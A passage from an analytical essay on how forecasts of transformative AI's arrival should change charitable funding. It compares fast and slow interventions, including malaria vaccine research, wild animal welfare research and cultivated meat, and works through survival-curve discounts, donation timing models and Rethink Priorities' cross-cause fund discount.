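| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 4 | 20 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Early treatment services for schizophrenia | 6 | 18 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 49 | 0.03 | 1.5 |

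The result for amlodipine changes tenfold depending on what we assume AI can skip. The totals are somewhat too long for this purpose because some patients probably benefited before the national roll-out, but they can also leave out earlier discovery work, which makes them too short.

The first malaria vaccine took longer than most of these. According to *Malaria vaccines*, a review of about sixty years of work, the drug company GSK and an American army research institute created the vaccine, RTS,S, in 1987. A 1996 study compared ingredients meant to strengthen the immune response. Researchers then tested the vaccine on more than 2,000 children in Mozambique in 2003–04 and on 15,459 children in seven countries between 2009 and 2014.

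European regulators gave the malaria vaccine a favourable opinion in 2015, and the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a pilot programme in January 2016. The pilot began in April 2019, and the WHO recommended wide use on 6 October 2021. Cameroon became the first country to add the vaccine to its routine programme on 22 January 2024, according to WHO's *Cameroon vaccinates against malaria*.

The pilot came 32 years after the vaccine was created. If AI could repeat the work at once, a project that took as long today would gain only 0.2 expected years under the short forecast and 24 under the long one. But only nine of the 32 years came before the 1996 comparison. If AI could skip just those nine, the gain under the short forecast would be 3.1 years. A funder who joined such a project in January 2016 would have waited just over three years for the pilot.

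### How much faster AI could make the work

Research that starts now can use AI tools that the developers of RTS,S did not have. ITEdgeNews' *Policy Cures Research release new data on the impact of global health* says the discovery stage currently takes three to five years on average and that AI could reduce this to one. Center for Policy Impact's *Reforming the research and development ecosystem for neglected diseases, emerging infectious diseases* (2024) says AI can reduce it to less than a year, and that harmonising regulators' rules could reduce approval to one or two years. In its *Implementation Report 2026*, IPPS, an international secretariat for pandemic preparedness, also expects AI to shorten development but warns that the same tools could create new biological risks.

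These figures describe what AI could do, so a funder should ask a particular team how much time it expects to save. If a team saves three years on a ten-year project, the expected gain rises from 2.7 years to 3.9 (about 40%) under the short forecast, and from 38 to 40 under the long one. Faster tools therefore matter more to someone who expects AI soon. But rival teams can use them too, which reduces g.

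Trials and approval can also become faster without AI. *The research foundation for COVID-19 vaccine development* notes that vaccines had previously taken more than ten years on average, while effective COVID-19 vaccines appeared less than a year after scientists identified the virus. Even the accelerated response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak had taken five years from the start of human trials. In June 2020, Hanney and colleagues identified four ways to save time: spending more, running stages in parallel, accepting more risk and improving procedures. They add that makers of HIV drugs had the shortest final trials because American regulators let them apply for approval before completing large-scale studies.

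The lag before AI repeats a result is therefore partly a choice by governments. If they treated AI's discoveries as urgently as COVID-19 vaccines, the lag might be one year. For the drug with four years of laboratory work and six of trials, a one-year lag reduces the gain under the short forecast from 5.5 years to 3.1. The pandemic was unusual, since it made one disease the top priority everywhere and lockdowns stopped much of the competing research. A lag of around five years, as with Ebola, seems a more reasonable starting point for a serious disease that isn't an emergency. The lag could be longer for a neglected disease, since companies have little reason to pay for the trials.

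### Research that later AI would need

The fast COVID-19 vaccines relied on decades of earlier research, particularly on HIV. Teams at the University of Oxford and the American company Inovio had already worked on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related virus. Research that has not yet helped anyone can therefore shorten later work, and some of it might shorten AI's work too. For example, even a very capable AI might not be able to work out from every published paper on malaria which mosquitoes in northern Ghana resist a new insecticide, because someone has to collect them.

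Suppose a survey of those mosquitoes takes three years, and AI would need the same data and couldn't collect them any faster. AI's result comes three years sooner if the team finishes before AI arrives, and two years sooner if AI arrives after two years. The expected saving is the sum of the survival curve over the first three years, which is 2.5 years under the short forecast and 2.9 under the long one.

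The survey keeps about 85% of its value as an input even under the short forecast. An early arrival may help, since data collected in 2028 would be more useful to an AI that arrives in 2032 than to one that arrives in 2050, when the mosquitoes may have changed. But the time saved depends on how long AI would take to collect the data itself. If it could finish the survey in one year, doing the survey now would save an expected nine months or so under the short forecast.

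In a discussion under *Transformative AI and wild animals*, the post's author thinks that, at least on short timelines, rapid progress in software is more likely than a manufacturing boom that puts a laboratory in every scientist's house. Physical equipment would then still be scarce after AI arrives. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI-enabled protein design* argues for maintaining advanced research facilities at universities and other non-commercial institutions because they can switch quickly to work on a new health crisis. Trained field staff could be useful for the same reason, although they may leave or retire before their skills are needed.

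Trial results, including those from failed trials, are another likely input. Morris and colleagues cite a review in which trials with negative or null results took six to eight years to be published, compared with four to five for trials with positive results. Paying to release such data sooner could be a cheap way to help today's researchers and a later AI.

### Wild animals and cultivated meat

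Some research depends on so many conditions that AI may not be the main threat to its success. Wild animal welfare research, for example, aims to find out how wild animals live and, eventually, how to reduce their suffering on a large scale. To succeed, it may need fifteen years or more of steady funding, stable politics, universities willing to employ the researchers, governments that act on environmental evidence, and continued human influence over wild places.

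If each of those five conditions has a 97% chance of surviving each year, the chance that all five last fifteen years is 0.97^75, or 10%. The short forecast reduces that to 1.8%, and the long one to 7.4%. If each condition instead has a 99% chance a year, the starting figure is 47%. (These rates are illustrative, and the multiplication is too pessimistic if the same event would break several conditions at once.)

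The Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds this research, chose a slow strategy deliberately. *Wild Animal Initiative when does research become impact* explains that it has been building a self-sustaining academic field, and has not been looking for whatever it could put into practice soonest. Meyer Shorb, writing about the charity's strategy, says the most plausible way it could be wrong is that AI changes research so much that academia becomes irrelevant. The charity has looked for a strategy that would hold up better and has not found one. (Keeping a small field alive as an option is a separate reason to fund it.)

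*What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* names cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, as one of the clearest cases where research might have no effect before AI arrives. When the post appeared, companies sold it only in tiny amounts and nobody manufactured it industrially, and a new industry can grow only so fast. Even after demand for ordinary meat falls, farms take time to respond. American beef cattle are 18 to 22 months old at slaughter, so farmers have already committed to much of the beef supply for that period.

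If cultivated meat is fifteen years from replacing much ordinary meat, successful research gains 1.5 years under the short forecast. An AI that repeated the research might still need ten years to build the factories, and that lag would raise the gain to 4.9 years. The lag matters only if people are still farming animals during it. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that they would not be, and a reader who agrees would leave the lag at zero.

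### What keeps its value under the short forecast

The table compares four projects that would each bring a result forward by five years if AI never arrived. It assumes that all four succeed.

| Research | Years until use | Years AI needs to repeat it | Years gained, short forecast | Years gained, long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final trial of an existing vaccine | 2 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Study of how to deliver an existing product | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
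| New drug with ten years of trials and approval ahead | 15 | 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Slow project that AI could repeat at once | 15 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Late-stage trials keep nearly all their value because what they test is close to use and AI would have to run its own trials. Quick studies of delivery keep more than half because they produce benefits before AI is likely to arrive. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* similarly recommends that animal research favour rough estimates that can guide decisions soon over slower academic work. Field surveys and other data that AI would need also keep much of their value, as long as AI could not collect them much faster itself. Early laboratory work loses the most value when AI could do both the discovery and all the later work.

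Other research, such as advice on preparing for AI's arrival, would be worth much less if it came afterwards. Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, has invited proposals on how a world transformed by AI might change people's health and incomes, and on how to respond.

A short forecast alone does not rule out slower research. In *Should global health donors focus on R&D?*, a commenter who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about four years says research has little time to make a difference, and recommends bed nets and cash transfers. Under that forecast, a successful ten-year project would bring its result forward by about one year in expectation, if AI could repeat the work at once. That year may still be worth a great deal. Malaria kills nearly 14,000 people a year in Cameroon, according to *A turning point* (Akua, 2024). A new vaccine that prevented a tenth of those deaths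 would save about 1,400 lives there for each year it came sooner.

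## Choosing between fast and slow interventions, and when to spend

For a funder choosing between bed nets and vaccine research, a discount matters only if it changes which one does more good per dollar. Ben West, who co-wrote the animal welfare review discussed earlier, gives an example in the comments under *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* One campaign saves 4 animals a year indefinitely, and another saves 5 a year for ten years. If farming ends in 20 years, the first saves 80 animals and the second saves 50. If farming ends in ten years, the first saves 40 and the second still saves 50.

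The two campaigns are equal if farming ends in 12.5 years. The table shows why we cannot choose between them by comparing that figure with a forecast's median date. Its last three rows assume that farming ends when the forecast AI arrives.

| When farming ends | 4 a year indefinitely | 5 a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| In exactly 10 years | 40 | 50 |
| In exactly 20 years | 80 | 50 |
| Short forecast (median 6 years) | 33 | 28 |
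| Long forecast | 186 | 45 |
| Constant hazard with a median of 4 years | 21.1 | 21.8 |

The indefinite campaign does better even under the short forecast, whose median is well under 12.5 years. The ten-year campaign gains about 6 animals in the first decade, but farming has a 31% chance of outlasting that decade, and those cases are worth about 10 animals to the indefinite campaign. With a constant hazard, the ten-year campaign does better only if farming has less than a 20% chance of lasting more than ten years, which requires a median of less than about 4.3 years. Metaculus's latest date is about four years away, just under that threshold.

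West argued that delaying tactics may be relatively more valuable if AI comes soon. For example, if a farm takes five years to build and farming ends in ten, delaying construction by five years is as good as preventing it. Another commenter pointed out that the delay removes the same five years of farming whether farming ends in ten years or twenty. The two eventually agreed that an early end makes the delay relatively better only because it makes longer-lasting alternatives worse. A delay whose benefits came decades later would also become less valuable.

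### How much larger a late payoff must be

Suppose an intervention produces its whole benefit in year t, or nothing if AI arrives first. To match a benefit available immediately, it must be larger by a factor of:

Break-even multiple = 1 ÷ S(t)

If arrival ends the benefit only with probability q, S(t) is the survival curve adjusted for q. The table gives the multiple for several dates.

| Year of payoff | Short forecast | Long forecast | Equal weight on both | Short forecast, q of 50% |
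|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 32 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The equal-weight column averages the survival probabilities before dividing. Averaging the multiples instead would give 5.8 for year 20, more than twice the correct figure. The last column always stays below 2 because the multiple cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − q). A funder who thinks a benefit has a 50% chance of surviving AI's arrival should therefore accept any payoff at least twice as large as the immediate one, however late it comes.

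A 2026 EA Forum post argues that probably few people put the chance of a largely unchanged world in ten years below 10%. It concludes that a long-term intervention is still the better choice if it is worth more than five times as much as a short-term one.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. At 10% survival, the multiple needed is ten, and a payoff five times as large has an expected value of only half the immediate one. A multiple of five requires a survival chance of at least 20%. (If the five already allows for the chance that the world changes, the conclusion is true, but then the 10% does no work.)

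The author may still be right about many real choices. Under the short forecast, the chance of no arrival within ten years is 31%, so five times the value is more than enough for a payoff in ten years, and it remains enough for payoffs up to almost 14 years away. The author also guesses that AI improves short-term work relative to medium-term work by a factor of perhaps three or four, close to the short forecast's factor of 3.2 for year ten.

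### Dividing a budget between fast and slow work

A funder with a large budget can pay for both fast and slow interventions and spread the spending over many years. Tristan Cook built a model of this choice in 2022. In the model, fast interventions, such as pain relief, help only in the year when the funder pays for them. Slow ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, help a little in the first year and continue to help in later years.

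1. The funder has a pot of money that earns interest. Each year, some goes to fast work, some to slow work and the rest stays invested.
2. Fast spending does good in that year only, and each extra dollar spent in the same year does less good than the last.
3. Slow spending adds to a stock of finished work, also with diminishing returns. The stock does good every year but loses a fixed share of its size as its effects wash out.
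4. The good done in each year counts only if AGI has not arrived. A separate discount covers other risks and the chance that good opportunities dry up.
5. There is some chance of a one-year warning before AGI arrives, in which case the funder spends everything left on fast work.

The first and third steps amount to two equations:

Change in money = interest − fast spending − slow spending

Change in slow stock = new slow work − washout rate × existing stock

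The model then finds the yearly spending that does the most expected good.

In Cook's first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast work does five times as much good as the best slow work in the first year, but a quarter as much over the long run, before discounting for AI or anything else. Money earns 5% a year, the other discount is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. The second example changes only the forecast, to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, which raises the model's spending on fast work. Cook notes that some of the fast spending in the first example is unrelated to AI and occurs because the funder has run out of the best slow opportunities.

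A rough calculation shows why the second forecast moves some of the budget, but not all of it, away from slow work. If slow work does 1 unit of good in its first year and 20 in total, and its benefits fade at a steady rate, they must shrink by 5% a year. Fast work does 5 units. The table shows the value of the first dollar of slow spending after the 3% discount. It treats each forecast as a constant hazard, starting in 2022 for Cook's dates and in 2026 for the reference forecasts.

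| Forecast | First slow dollar | First fast dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 5 |
| Long forecast | 10.3 | 5 |
| 50% by 2040 (Cook) | 8.9 | 5 |
| 50% by 2030 (Cook) | 6.5 | 5 |
| Short forecast | 5.6 | 5 |

Slow work is initially the better choice in every row, but its advantage shrinks, so diminishing returns give the funder reason to switch to fast work sooner. Fast work would be the better choice from the start only if the median AI timeline were less than about five years.

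The warning makes it safer to hold money back. Under the short forecast, there is a 10.9% chance that AI arrives while a dollar is held for a year. If half of arrivals come with a warning, the chance of losing the dollar before it is spent falls from 10.9% to about 5.5%, which is still slightly more than the interest offsets. Cook suggests that funders consider preparing to spend on fast work at short notice, since a year is little time to find good uses for a whole endowment.

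Cook describes the model as illustrative, not very robust, and sensitive to its inputs. It assumes that opportunities to do good never change, which is doubtful if AI is already making medicine cheaper or companies harder to influence. He calls its treatment of non-AI risks "slapdash". The model also rescales the forecast of AI's arrival to fit a finite period, which makes AI arrive too early and so favours fast interventions. Cook endorses only weak versions of his conclusions, namely that funders should count the AI discount and speed up a little.

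### How quickly to spend

A donor can also decide how fast to give separately from what to fund. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity (the point at which AI transforms everything) and aims to give equal amounts each year until then. A donor certain that the singularity is five years away would give 20% of the starting sum each year, and one certain that it is ten years away would give 10%. For a donor who thinks the two dates are equally likely, Dickens puts half the money into each plan. That donor gives 15% a year for the first five years, then 5% a year for the next five if the singularity hasn't happened by then.

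Applied to a constant hazard h, with no investment returns, the same method makes the first year's share:

−h × ln(h) ÷ (1 − h)

The share is 27% under the short forecast and 8% under the long one. It then falls each year, to 16% and 6% in year two.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier model for people who fund AI safety, gives a much slower rate. It finds that even an aggressive forecast never justifies spending more than 5% a year, though its author says the model is wrong. It also treats all AI safety donors as one pool, so its rate isn't advice for a single donor to a health charity. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes something like Cook's warning, which it calls a fire alarm, but its funder is buying research and influence to make AI safe. That work is useful only if it is done before arrival, whereas pain relief helps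 immediately. The models have only one conclusion in common, that an earlier date is a reason to spend faster, so a donor should check what a model assumes money is for before using its percentage.

### One discount for every programme

Some funders reduce the value of all their non-AI work by a single percentage. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds. Rethink Priorities lists two for global health, three for animals, and one each for nuclear risk, biosecurity and AI. The launch version of its model discounted the seven funds that do not work on AI risk, including those for nuclear risk and biosecurity.

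The 40% discount covers both extinction and the possibility that AI makes existing charities' work irrelevant. In the discussion under the announcement, Rethink Priorities explained that a staff member chose the figure using his own judgement, after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies.

A reader who doubted that ordinary animal welfare work deserved 46% of the money had asked what the discount included. The staff member replied that even a 90% discount would not move much more money to AI. It would also leave less for catastrophic risks as a whole, probably because the same discount would apply to nuclear and biosecurity work. The model combines 14 worldviews that differ in attitudes to risk and in the value given to animals, and each fund's next dollar does less good as its budget grows. Under a worldview that avoids long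 shots, lowering the estimated value of work on hens isn't enough to shift money to AI policy.

A uniform cut can change how the seven funds compare with the AI fund, but not how they compare with one another. If programme A does more good per dollar than programme B, then 60% of A's value is still more than 60% of B's. A discount that depends on timing can reverse the order. Suppose that, with AI ignored, immediate pain relief is worth 1 unit per dollar, a programme with even benefits over ten years is worth 1.5, and deworming is worth 2.5. (The values are illustrative.)

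| Discount | Pain relief | Ten-year programme | Deworming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Uniform 40% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Long forecast | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Equal weight on both forecasts | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| Short forecast | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

If arrival ends the benefit, a 40% discount is right for a single payoff 24 years away under the long forecast, or about four and a half years away under the short one. The discount should be smaller for earlier payoffs and larger for later ones. For the shrimp stunner discussed earlier, 40% is too small under the short forecast and much too large under the long one.

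Rethink's staff member thought that refining the 40% mattered less than separating a lower chance of success from lower effectiveness and accounting for when each cause's effects occur. He also defended the large share for animals, arguing that a donation to an animal welfare fund does not commit the fund to today's campaigns forever, and that AI might make monitoring farms much cheaper. The reader replied that organisations can be slow to change. A funder can reasonably count some ability to adapt, but should lower q only for the funds that have it, since a fund tied to one kind of pledge has much less.

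By November 2026, Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* had replaced the uniform cut with a multiplier for each fund that covers the effects of transformative AI other than extinction, which is modelled separately. The multiplier can be above one, for instance if AI speeds up the research a fund pays for. This can change how the funds rank, but a fund that pays for different programmes, such as vaccines and deworming, still gets one multiplier for all of them.

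The launch model also had weights for six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, and users of its public version, Donor Compass, can change them. A user comparing the health and animal funds by timing could enter the average survival probability for each period, but would first have to remove the separate AI discount. Under the short forecast, the probabilities are about 72% for the first five years, 40% for the next five, 18% for years 10 to 20 and 1% for years 20 to 100. Under the long forecast, they are 94%, 84%, 72% and 31%. The user would also have to ignore the result for the AI fund, because its benefits are supposed to outlast AI's arrival.

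### Should the money go to AI instead?

A critic of Cook's model thought it close to parody for a funder convinced that AI was about to transform the world to rush to buy short-lived relief. The critic argued that such a funder should prepare for the change or try to influence it. The critic also assumed that most global health funders think transformative AI this century is too unlikely to affect their calculations.

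Another commenter was less sure, and suspected that many people think about AI and global health separately, or doubt that they can do anything useful about AI. Cook replied that health and animal work is worthwhile in its own right, and that a lot of money is already earmarked for it. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* similarly argues that many AI projects are highly speculative, and that a transformation in ten years does not help people who are suffering now.

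A donor who is free to fund anything has to compare pain relief with the best available AI work. A survival curve can't be used for that comparison because AI work aims to change when AI arrives or what follows. But the discount does help a foundation that may fund only health and education choose between bed nets and schools. Some interventions also count as both AI and non-AI work. For example, a campaign that changes how people think about hens might affect the values that companies build into AI, and its largest benefits could then come after AI arrives.

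### Investing until after arrival

Dickens assumes that money is useless after AI transforms the world. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue nearly the opposite. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow, plausibly by a factor of 10 to 100, and that markets have not priced this in. They make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, rather than before it.

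Whether a health donor should follow them depends on three numbers:

Value of saving a dollar = p × R × c

Saving is better than spending now if p × R × c is greater than one, where p is the chance that the donor can still use the money later, R is the factor by which it will have grown by then, and c is how much good a dollar will do then compared with now.

The most neglected of these is probably c. If AI makes the beneficiaries ten times richer and an extra dollar then does a tenth as much good, c is 0.1. Saving for a tenfold return then does no more good than giving now, even if p is 100%. With a hundredfold return and a p of 50%, saving does five times as much good. The case for saving therefore depends on investors' wealth growing much faster than poor people's incomes. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly to poor countries has a reason to save, but also less reason to discount slow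 programmes.

For lives saved, c may be close to zero. If AI leads to the eradication of malaria, a donor with a hundred times as much money will have no malaria deaths left to prevent.

Rethink Priorities thinks the returns and new opportunities could be large enough that donors who don't mind risk should consider saving a decent proportion of their money. It warns that markets can crash, governments may seize extraordinary gains, donors may lose their motivation, and each dollar will do less if many people save for the same moment. Its rough advice is to give at least 2–8% over the period before transformative AI, to give more now if transformative AI seems unlikely within a decade, and to give more later if AGI hasn't arrived.

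Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that people should spend while humans still have some power, and that donating now creates more places to donate in one to five years. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best use of money will often be to spend it now on whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time, rather than to invest it or give it in the ordinary way. For a health funder, that might mean paying for the clinic records and delivery networks that a much larger programme would need.

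Donors may also choose better if they wait. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, an account that can give only to charities. They regretted it a year later because they had come to think the best opportunities were elsewhere, though they did not think this outweighed the case for giving now. The example supports keeping money flexible at least as much as saving it, since the donor's mistake was to restrict it.

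### Dislike of long odds

Some people avoid slow work even when the expected value favours it. Suppose a slow project has a 5% chance of doing 30 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 1.5 units, but many donors would rather have a certain 1 unit. According to the same 2026 EA Forum argument, this dislike of probably making no difference, known as *difference-making risk aversion*, may explain part of the move towards short-term animal work.

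A funder may choose to be risk-averse in this way, but should apply that aversion after calculating the expected value. Raising the hazard rate to reflect unease would hide a preference in the forecast. Rethink's model keeps the two separate by giving each worldview a risk profile, and some of these profiles penalise funds that may well have no impact.

AI also makes it less effective to spread money across many projects that are each unlikely to succeed. If ten projects each had an independent 10% chance of success, a funder who backed them all would have a 65% chance of at least one success. But if all ten pay off in year 20 and fail only if AI arrives first, they succeed or fail together, so under the short forecast the chance of any success stays at 10%. A funder who wants to be fairly sure of achieving something therefore needs to include some fast projects.

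Funders also have ordinary reasons to favour fast work when the estimates are close. They can find out sooner whether it has succeeded and learn from the result, and few other funders are looking for it. If a donor slightly preferred wild animal research to shrimp stunning, with wide error bars on both, a sharp AI discount on the research should reverse the choice, even if nobody can calculate the discount exactly.

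### Keeping a slow field alive

If every funder made that switch, the small field of wild animal research might disappear. Its researchers would find other jobs, and if AI came late, somebody would have to train new ones. According to the forum argument, this would be a serious loss even if the field's approach had only a 10% chance of still being relevant over the next twenty years, so a small share of funding should go to preserving it.

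How much to spend on keeping a research field going depends on what it would cost to restart it. Suppose $1 million a year supports a few research groups, and the funder stops paying if AI arrives. Under the short forecast, the expected cost over ten years is $6.3 million, and there is a 31% chance that the field is still needed at the end. Ignoring anything the researchers discover in the meantime, the spending is worthwhile if having a working field in year ten would be worth at least $20 million more than having to rebuild one. Under the long forecast, the threshold is about $11 million.

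This can easily count the same benefits twice. If the funder has already credited the research with everything it might achieve by 2045, the option adds nothing to that total. The option's value is only in avoiding the extra cost and delay of rebuilding the field, and it applies to money that stops the field from closing, not to a twentieth grant to a healthy field.

The option is also worth less if the same people could return quickly or others could replace them. The reader who questioned Rethink's discount guessed that biosecurity specialists would find it easier than animal advocates to move to new work during an AI transition. If so, a biosecurity funder could end a slow project and move its staff to more urgent work, while an animal funder might have to keep funding a slow project to retain its staff.
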